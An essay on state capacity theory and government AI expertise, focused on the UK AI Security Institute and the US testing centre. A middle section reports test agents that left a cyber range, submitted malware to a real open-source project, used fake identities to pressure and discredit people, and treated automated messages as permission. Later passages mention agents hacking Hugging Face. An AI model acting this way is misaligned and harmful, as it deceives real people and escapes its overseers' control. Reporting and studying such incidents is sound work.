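# State capacity and government technical expertise for governing AI

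## What state capacity means and why governments want their own AI experts

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out the policies it adopts. A government lacks capacity when it passes a law on water quality but has nobody to sample the rivers, or announces a tax it cannot collect. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied the idea for about forty years, mostly to understand why some states can tax, police and build while others mainly issue decrees.

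State capacity has lately become an issue in debates about artificial intelligence. A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, known in AI policy as frontier AI, and understand them far better than the officials responsible for overseeing them. Many people in AI policy therefore want governments to employ their own technical staff. These staff would carry out model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, preferably before its developer releases it. The case for this draws on general theories of the state. Some of those theories are hotly contested, though the contested parts matter less for AI than one might expect.

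### Three accounts of a capable state

Most later writers start from the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction, in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), between two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor in principle owned the whole country and could do as he liked with anyone he could reach, but most people were beyond his reach. A modern democracy has far less despotic power, but it can tax income at source, which no state managed before about 1850, and it can enforce its will within a day almost anywhere it governs.

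Mann crossed the two dimensions and got four ideal types:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (Egypt, Persia, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

State capacity in its current sense is roughly what Mann called infrastructural power, the state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout society. He added a qualification relevant to AI, that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak groups but feeble against dominant ones. A state that can track every waiter's wages may still have little power over a very rich company.

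Economists were slower to take an interest, because their models usually assumed a government that could already collect taxes and enforce contracts. Besley and Persson dropped that assumption in *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009). In each of their model's two periods, the government picks a tax rate *t* and a level of property protection *p*, the probability that a lender can seize the collateral when a borrower defaults. The tax rate cannot exceed τ, the state's fiscal capacity, because people can hide the remaining share of their earnings, 1 − τ, in the informal economy. Protection cannot exceed π, the state's legal capacity, which represents courts, judges and property registers. In the first period the government can pay to raise τ and π for the second, though each increase costs more than the last. It has to decide before it knows how much it will need public goods in the second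 period, for instance because of a war.

Besley and Persson found that legal and fiscal capacity usually reinforce each other. Better courts lead to more lending and output, so there is more to tax and the power to tax becomes more valuable. For AI, the timing of investment matters more than this reinforcement. A government can change a policy quickly, but it has to work with the capacity that earlier governments paid for. If the model applies to AI, governments need staff and test facilities in place before anyone can show that they are necessary.

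In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama assesses the quality of a bureaucracy by its capacity and autonomy, regardless of the ends it serves. Capacity consists of an agency's resources and the professionalism of its staff. Autonomy is the discretion politicians leave the agency, and it shrinks as they issue more mandates and more detailed ones. Fukuyama argues that an agency can have too little autonomy. In his view, Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could run efficiently if Congress did not require it to serve thinly used rural routes. An agency can also have too much, as the German and Japanese armed forces did when they took over foreign policy before the First and Second World Wars respectively. The best amount depends on capacity. One would want to constrain an agency full of incompetent appointees with rules, but give one full of well-trained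 professionals room to experiment.

Fukuyama also insisted on assessing agencies one at a time. Brazil's federal government is very uneven in quality, but it has well-known "islands of excellence" that a national average hides. A country's general reputation for good administration is therefore weak evidence about whether its government can test an AI model.

### The trouble with measuring it

In Bet On It's *The Underbelly of State Capacity*, the economist Bryan Caplan observed that tax revenue per head is one of the most common measures of state capacity. It is a practical measure because every state collects taxes and data exist. But a state may choose to collect little. The United States raised far more tax during the two world wars than before or after them, so it evidently could have collected more in peacetime. Governments can also waste revenue, and some rely on oil or foreign aid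 and hardly tax at all. *State Capacity and Economic Growth* (Ogilvie, 2023), an economic historian's survey of the period from about 1500 to 1850, instead recommended studying what states spent money on, from wars and courts to industrial policy.

Fukuyama rejected, for good reasons, measuring state capacity by results such as literacy or clean water. Results depend on much besides the state. The Coleman Report on American schools in the 1960s, for example, found that pupils' families and friends mattered far more to how they did at school than what the public sector put in. It is also circular to measure capacity by literacy and then use capacity to explain literacy. Fukuyama advised treating results as something the quality of the state might explain, and measuring that quality separately.

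It is hard to keep measures of state capacity separate from measures of results. In *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism*, Murphy and O'Reilly (2020) built an index from four variables scored by country experts: how the state raises revenue, whether it spends on the public or on favoured groups, how much of its territory it controls, and how equally it provides basic education. The education variable looks a lot like a result. Murphy and O'Reilly argue that every government tries to run schools or would if it could, so the differences show which ones can. That is reasonable, but it does not solve the Coleman problem.

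Anyone judging how well a government oversees AI faces the same problem. A year without a disaster might be due to a competent agency, cautious companies, or luck.

### Cowen's capable state, and whether capacity causes anything

In *What libertarianism has become and will become* (Marginal Revolution, 2020), the economist Tyler Cowen made state capacity the basis of a political position he called "State Capacity Libertarianism." He argued that markets are very powerful and need a strong state to maintain and extend them. In his view, a strong state need not be large or tyrannical, and he thought Denmark should have a smaller government even though it is among the freer and more secure places in the world. He attributed many American failures to excess regulation, and many others to a government that cannot do things such as fix traffic congestion or improve its schools. He also warned that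 rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous, citing Germany and Japan, and said he was not calling for massive regulation of the big technology companies.

Within days, the economists Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter objected in a reply for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), summarising a paper they had already written. They pointed out that there are poor countries with weak states, rich ones with strong states, and poor ones with strong states, such as the Soviet Union, but that nobody can name a rich country with a weak state. *State Capacity and Economic Development* (Geloso and Salter, 2018) argues that such countries don't last, because a society that gets rich without a strong state attracts predators, and then either a stronger neighbour absorbs it or it builds a strong state to defend itself. On this account, growth comes first and a country needs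 state capacity to keep its prosperity, whereas Cowen's readers would take the missing cases as a sign that strong states make countries rich.

The economic historian Mark Koyama has defended the concept against a similar complaint from Caplan. In *Koyama Responds on State Capacity*, he conceded that state capacity "didn't cause growth", which he attributed to trade, markets and invention. He argued that it can help explain why war did not destroy British prosperity as it had destroyed that of Renaissance Italy and Song China. This is very close to Geloso and Salter's view. The remaining disagreement is over the wider literature. Koyama argues that a sceptic can always find another explanation for a single paper, but that many papers with similar findings deserve some weight.

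Statistical studies have not settled whether markets and capable states need each other, as Cowen argues. Murphy and O'Reilly regressed growth on economic freedom, state capacity and the product of the two, controlling for income and for fixed differences between countries. If Cowen is right, the product should have a positive effect on growth. They found no strong support for this and concluded that, as a first approximation, freedom and capacity substitute for each other, though capacity did seem to play some role. Trung Vu later estimated, using data from 1960 to 2022, that a one-standard-deviation rise in capacity is associated with 6–7% higher income per person, less than half of what conventional methods imply. Cowen shared this estimate in Marginal Revolution's *State capacity and economic development* (2024), commenting that he is never sure such results show more than that "most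 good things come together at the macro level."

Most of this debate can stay unresolved for AI policy, because the claim that a regulator needs technical staff to enforce a technical rule does not depend on whether strong states made Britain rich. Another point from Geloso and Salter does apply. One cannot infer from a state's capacity how its rulers will use it, so explaining why a capable state serves the public requires an account of its rulers' incentives and information. An agency full of excellent AI engineers could protect the public or help the government surveil people.

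### Hammond's "AI and Leviathan"

Samuel Hammond, another economist, reported in *Three Motivations for "State Capacity Libertarianism"* (2020) that his own views had moved in the direction Cowen described. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, he asked what AI would do to the capable state. The series opens with a thought experiment about cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. A society could adapt its norms and stop minding, protect itself with lead underwear and thicker walls, or build an enforcement apparatus to inspect everyone's glasses. It could not rely on everyone choosing not to wear them, since each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do. Hammond considers AI very similar to those glasses because it extracts information from data that used to be noise.

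Hammond explains the mechanism in the second essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation published five days later. He started from Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, which holds that organisations do a job themselves when bargaining with outsiders and monitoring them would cost more. He applied this to states, so that a technology that changes those costs also changes what governments are useful for. He then assumed that AI spreads through private firms much faster than through public agencies, and that liberal constitutions limit what the state may do with AI even when it has it. For example, government use of a near-perfect lie detector would conflict with the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination, while an employer could use one on a covert recording of a worker's face. Together, he wrote, these assumptions suggest "a net weakening of liberal governments relative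 to the rest of society."

He foresaw two bad endings. In one, governments notice the threat to their sovereignty and clamp down, creating an AI Leviathan with surveillance everywhere. In the other, the state fragments, and private organisations that use AI well provide security and order to those who sign up, in something like a new Middle Ages. He preferred a third way, in which governments adopt AI themselves, give up the functions it makes obsolete and negotiate a new social contract. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) later restated the two dangers as a "despotic Leviathan" and an "absent Leviathan", with free societies in a narrow corridor between them.

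The historical analogy is the weakest part of Hammond's argument. He compared AI to the printing press, which he linked to the English Civil War, but by his own account the press arrived two centuries before that war, and the war's causes were "complex and manifold." In the third essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation published that September, he said his null hypothesis was that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as print. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts it, which seems generous for a claim that rests largely on one case. He also says that print eventually consolidated the nation-state.

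Hammond's best modern evidence also weakens his argument. He cited Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and the telegraph helped the American federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by making it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI also makes monitoring easier, so whether states shrink or grow depends on who adopts it faster, and Hammond asserted the answer without measuring it. Mann had pointed out long before that literacy, coinage and fast communication belonged to whole societies and never to states alone, and states grew stronger with them anyway. Hammond's argument still supports a conditional warning that agencies will lose ground if they adopt AI much more slowly than the firms they oversee. That is reason enough for governments to hire experts, even if the state isn't going to collapse.

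### The case for in-house experts, step by step

The British government briefly set out the official argument for having its own AI experts when it founded its testing institute in November 2023. Its reasoning deserves scrutiny because it had a new institute to justify.

The case for government AI expertise begins with unequal knowledge of AI. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described "large insight gaps" between industry, governments, academia and the public. Few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, most evaluations took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Evaluators independent of the developers are therefore needed, but it doesn't yet follow that they should be civil servants.

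Rules also depend on measurements. Suppose a legislature forbids the release of any model that gives serious help to a person making a biological weapon. The ban is undefined until someone decides which tasks to test, how hard testers should try to get the model to help, and what score counts as serious help. If officials cannot make those choices, the companies will, and they will then be defining the rule they have to follow. The British ministers said that governments would need to understand the technology better before they could make effective policy. They also acknowledged the limits of testing and said the institute would not declare any system "safe".

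A government can buy some technical knowledge, but it needs its own experts to do the buying. Fukuyama remarked that people outside a profession find it hard to judge the quality of a professional's work, and a ministry faces this problem when two consultants' reports disagree about a model. Hammond's use of Coase supports the same conclusion, since contractors are hard to monitor and in-house work makes more sense as trust falls. *Learning as infrastructure* (Ballesteros, 2025) lists the skill of buying and overseeing AI among the things public servants now have to learn, alongside basic technical literacy. I think the need for experts to do the buying is the strongest step in the argument that the general theory of the state supports.

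To find out whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, a tester has to know which details matter, and states classify those details. Governments routinely give contractors security clearances, so the British government overstated things a little when it concluded that "only governments" can run such tests. But someone inside government still has to decide what the contractor may see and whether the answer makes sense.

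### Could outside evaluators do the job instead?

Supporters of the main alternative agree that developers need independent checking but doubt that governments can hire the people to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the most thorough version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find better methods. Each AI company would have to hire one. Private regulators could move faster than government and offer salaries that no civil service pays, but companies might choose the most lenient one. To prevent that, the government would need experts who can tell when a licensed regulator is failing.

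Some AI companies already give outside evaluators access under a looser arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other groups. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluators on these terms may well see more than most officials do, but their access depends on the company's consent and the limits it negotiated, and no law requires other companies to do the same.

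Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh had objected to this dependence a few weeks earlier in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They argued that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors the companies select, an arrangement nobody would accept for cars or medicines. They want a federal clearinghouse, funded by fees from developers who opt in, to accredit auditors against minimum standards and decide which auditor examines which company.

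They argue on legal grounds against giving the work to an ordinary agency. In their view, two Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence that such an agency would need. *Loper Bright* ended judges' habit of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and *Slaughter* concerns the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. This is a serious argument against relying on government testers alone. It also applies partly to the clearinghouse, since a body under direct government oversight is open to some of the same political pressure. In addition, a developer who dislikes the auditors can decline to opt in.

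In each of these schemes the government still needs enough expertise to write the standards, spot bad auditors and handle the classified tests. Outside evaluators can greatly reduce the number of experts a state needs to employ, but probably not to zero.

### Five things to compare

Whether a particular government can do this work depends on five things, most of which have a counterpart in the older theories.

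Skilled staff come first, since state capacity in Fukuyama's sense depends largely on who works in an agency. A head count is of little use without knowing whether the staff can design a test or only read the results of one. Agencies also need access to models, which is a modern case of what Mann describes as the state's reach into society. This access depends on whether testers get a model before its release, how long they have it, and whether the developer can withdraw it. Legal authority means powers granted by statute, such as the power to demand access, fine a company or stop a release. Without such powers, access lasts only as long as the company is willing to give it. Money pays for staff and for compute, the computing power needed to run and test large models. Without its own compute, even a well-staffed agency has to borrow the developer's machines.

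The fifth is independence. An agency needs distance from the companies it oversees to avoid regulatory capture, in which its decisions come to favour those companies' interests. It also needs some protection from the politicians it answers to, so that its staff, mandate and willingness to publish bad news outlast the minister or president who set it up.

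## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without legal powers

The United Kingdom is strong on some of these five points and weak on others. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has skilled staff, a steady budget, public compute and early access to leading models, but it has no legal power to demand that access or to stop a release because of what it finds.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The government modelled it on the Covid-era Vaccine Taskforce, a small team with an outside chair and direct access to the Prime Minister. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair, and the team soon took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, when Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made the team a permanent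 AI Safety Institute.

Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. He said its work would not change. He also said it would concentrate on crime and national security, start a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse, and not deal with freedom of speech.

It is hard to see how both could be entirely true, since the 2023 founding document listed AI's effects on society among the subjects to test. Some of that work survived. When describing itself, the AI Security Institute still gives human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research, alongside cyber misuse, alignment and autonomy, but it does not mention bias among them. Discrimination by AI systems is therefore mostly a matter for regulators, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the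 Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body co-ordinates them.

### Hiring experts into the civil service

AISI set out to work like a startup inside government, and by mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. Many of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director at the time, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, a background that is useful when the details of a test are secret.

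Pay was an obstacle to recruitment. The institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000, roughly half of which was a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil-service salary. This is high pay for a British official, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. AISI has to attract people in other ways, such as by offering early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence ministers.

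In mid-2026 the institute had a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. The annual increase depends on how many years this money covers. Over two years it would nearly double the annual budget, and over four it would raise it by a little under half.

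The institute's leadership has changed since then. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's new post, which she combines with advising the government's AI Taskforce on security. By November Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell were the institute's two directors. It is also unclear which department the institute belongs to. At the end of November its website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had taken charge of other science bodies and shared the AI minister with the Cabinet Office.

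### A test that reached real people

AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent works alone over many steps to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data. In July 2026 its staff were comparing a new range with an old one, using seven models and 122 runs. They had given the agents open internet access to download tools. They had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do.

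On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, staff then discovered that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. SC Media reports that a 24-year-old outsider warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware, and the agent used another fake account to discredit him. The maintainer refused the code. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

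AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and the other two occurred in one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't give a reliable rate of misbehaviour, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts.

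AISI accepted much of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the task. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also had no system designed to monitor evaluations as they ran. It disclosed all this on 4 August, a week after the alert, and promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and a review by METR.

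The AI Security Institute's staff had set out to measure hacking skill, and they learned about the deception because a general alarm went off after three days. The institute was therefore too generous when it also described the episode as exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in a controlled evaluation. Its staff acknowledged that the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on alert humans.

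The follow-up work is stronger evidence of the institute's expertise. In September, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, using other language models to simulate the internet so that nothing could reach a real person. With cyber safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks more often than its two predecessors. It frequently asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval. More explicit rules against internet use reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

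A month later, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the most natural excuse for the model, that it thought everything was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

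A tester doing this work needs models with their safeguards removed, and staff who can build a convincing simulation and interpret what the model does in it. A ministry that relied only on consultants would have struggled even to commission the work.

### The letter of 29 November

In late November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), also wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. It warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The directors could not tell how far the process would go, or whether AI might eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain".

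Burnham received the letter on a Sunday and read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. The Prime Minister said he would release the letter that afternoon, which he did, and set out four principles:

- Humans should keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly.
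- Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve good ends, which for Burnham included keeping powerful models away from bad actors.

He meant to take these into Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

Few regulators can get the head of government to read out a technical warning within a day. But Burnham had other influences besides the letter. He said he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there were worried about the pace and thought intervention was needed. He called his principles the start of a conversation, and none of them yet obliges a company to do anything.

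### Access by permission

AISI has always needed companies' agreement to test their models before deployment, and at first not all of them gave it. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, described how the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, despite what the companies had agreed at Bletchley Park. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

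Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would turn their voluntary commitments into legal duties and make AISI a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later Parliament had passed no such law. The institute has survived a change of party and more than one change of prime minister, and Burnham gave Sunak credit for founding it. Still, its existence depends on ministers' goodwill. Kyle changed its name and emphasis with an announcement, and a hostile successor could change much more the same way.

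The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised AISI's work but listed ten gaps around it. Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or where the thresholds of risk lie. The state has no statutory power to obtain a model, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before a release. Controls on training and on companies' internal use of models are insufficient, as are safeguards for irreversible releases. Those safeguards matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The remaining gaps concern liability and redress for people harmed by AI, and protection for whistleblowers.

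The committee wrote that "AISI is not a regulator". It held that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing the decision. AISI's role is therefore limited to measurement. Even if AISI had better access, a company could still release a model when the two disagree about whether it is safe.

There is a reasonable case for leaving access voluntary. The companies' record of giving access has improved since 2024. In a reply to Parliament in May 2026, carried by Westminster Brief, a minister said AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The companies also give AISI things that would be difficult to write into a statute, such as versions of their models with the filters off and a view of how they develop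 them. A firm that faces an inspector with the power to fine it may hand over only what the law requires. Most of the developers are American or Chinese, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself described them as outside Britain's jurisdictional reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but some companies might then launch there late or not at all.

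These arguments support keeping AISI on good terms with the companies more strongly than they support giving nobody legal powers. A separate regulator could demand models and stop releases while AISI continued as a research partner. But the regulator would need its own technical staff or have to borrow AISI's, and once AISI's findings could lead to a ban, companies might become as guarded with its researchers as with any inspector.

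Voluntary access is weakest for models that companies use internally. AISI's agreements centre on testing before release, but the letter to Burnham was about models that help to build other models, which can happen long before release. The July report also warned that capable agents could do harm during internal research. Companies also choose whether to report accidents inside their labs. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described how OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. She had to ask the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such an incident. Even companies that give evaluators access can limit what the public learns. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted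 much of the evidence in one evaluator's published report.

### Capture and the revolving door

An institute that relies on companies for access to their models, and recruits from them, is exposed to regulatory capture even if no one lobbies or bribes it. Its testers want early access to the next model, for as long as possible and with the safeguards off, and they know that a harsh report could make the developer less forthcoming. This can affect how strongly they word their conclusions, even without a threat from the company. The revolving door, the movement of staff between an industry and its overseers, creates a similar risk. A researcher who came from a company, has friends there and may go back for several times the salary could sincerely share its view of which risks are serious.

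A House of Lords committee warned early of a "real and growing" risk of capture in its study of large language models, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported that the committee also asked for better governance in the science department and the regulators to guard against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink". The risk for AISI also seems to be inadvertent capture.

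There is still little research on capture in AI policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, nine information management, and seven cultural influence through a company's prestige. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The interviews record which channels informed people worry about, but they don't measure how often a regulator actually changed a finding.

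AISI's published work this year is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. In July it named Anthropic's model as the main offender, and two months later it published unflattering results about OpenAI's newest model. But the July attack had left traces on a public website and at least one stranger had noticed it, so AISI could hardly have stayed silent. Outsiders cannot see AISI's private reports to companies, or what it left out of the public ones. Funding also deserves watching, because the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, gets £100 million from the Treasury and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

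These worries led to a political row over Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, had advised the Prime Minister on AI, and was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to stay on as ARIA's chair, which Onwurah called a "clear conflict of interest" two days later. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign as chair.

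Officials had known since 31 July. Science minister McDonald (2026) wrote in a letter to Onwurah that they had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help it. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, noted that the Guardian had reported that senior MPs forced him out, whereas Clifford presented the decision as his own. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted him as saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. He stayed until 6 November under stricter terms, which ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight.

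ARIA funds research and does not test or regulate Anthropic, so the affair is not evidence that AISI softened anything. It does show that officials thought recusals could manage an overlap that a parliamentary committee chair immediately found unacceptable. McDonald defended the safeguards but asked his officials to look for ways to strengthen the process. Recusal can keep Clifford out of a meeting about Anthropic, but he still knows how British ministers think, which is presumably valuable in a job dealing with governments.

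The usual reply to complaints about the revolving door is that the government has to hire experts from wherever they work. Companies ran most evaluations themselves in 2023, so a rule against hiring their former staff would have excluded many of the people who knew how to test a model, possibly including AISI's chief scientist. Someone who has worked at OpenAI may be the first to notice when OpenAI's evidence is weak. AISI also has staff from GCHQ, universities and the civil service, which somewhat reduces the companies' influence.

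That reply justifies hiring from the companies, but it doesn't settle what should happen afterwards. AISI could keep staff off evaluations of their former employers, publish their financial interests, and make them wait before joining a company whose models they had tested. A long wait would deter recruits, since AISI already pays poorly by industry standards. A statutory right of access to models would not deter them, and it would prevent a company from responding to a harsh report by withholding its next model.

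## The United States: a testing centre, federal hiring and advice to Congress

Like AISI, the American testing centre has no legal power to test a model unless the developer agrees. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's, even though most frontier developers are American. It has no permanent director, and in 2026 it stopped publishing its results.

### NIST and its voluntary framework

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's official measurement standards. NIST's staff develop measurement and calibration methods and write standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. They cannot fine a developer or order a model off the market.

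In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had requested in a law on AI research. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that wants a model to screen loan applications, for example, would govern the risk by deciding which executives answer for the model and what policies apply to it. Staff would map the risk by setting out the model's purpose, the people it could affect and the ways it could go wrong, such as rejecting sound applicants from certain neighbourhoods. They would measure how often that happens, before and after launch. They would manage the risks by ranking them and deciding whether to fix, accept or avoid each one, which may mean withdrawing the model.

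NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company can complete all four steps and still release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. Even voluntary guidance can change with the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing.

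### One centre, three names

President Biden's Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain founded its own. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the centre access to new models before and after release. Biden had also issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. That left voluntary agreements as the government's main way of learning about a model before its release.

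In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quoted him as complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, though the institute had no power to regulate. Its work changed less than the rhetoric about it. Lutnick told the centre to keep making voluntary agreements with companies and to evaluate American and foreign models, especially for whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. He also wanted it to secure American dominance of international AI standards. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Brad Carson, president of an advocacy group for AI regulation, who saw the core mission continuing under a new name and asked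 lawmakers for more resources and authority.

The centre was renamed a second time because Trump ordered agencies across the government on 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's long-standing web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

### The centre in 2026

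In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, and replaced him within days. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, described him as hired and then fired, but Mitchell's sources said the department changed its mind while he was still going through the paperwork. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had wanted unrestricted use of the company's technology. Politics may explain the timing, but the department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

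Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned after three months. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised a permanent successor within weeks. In November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still doing Fall's former job as well as his own.

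Congress has given the centre $10 million in each of the last three financial years. At $200,000 a year per employee, each year's funding would pay for 50 people, fewer than half as many technical staff as AISI has, and leave nothing for compute.

The centre had used its small budget to publish some useful work, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Then in June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials, arguing that published tests help outside researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In April the administration had apparently seen value in publishing tests too. It asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million, and the House Science Committee's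 *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) records that $5 million of the increase was for research on frontier models and "publishing of evaluations". The request would also have paid for 34 new AI posts.

### The June order moves testing towards the spies

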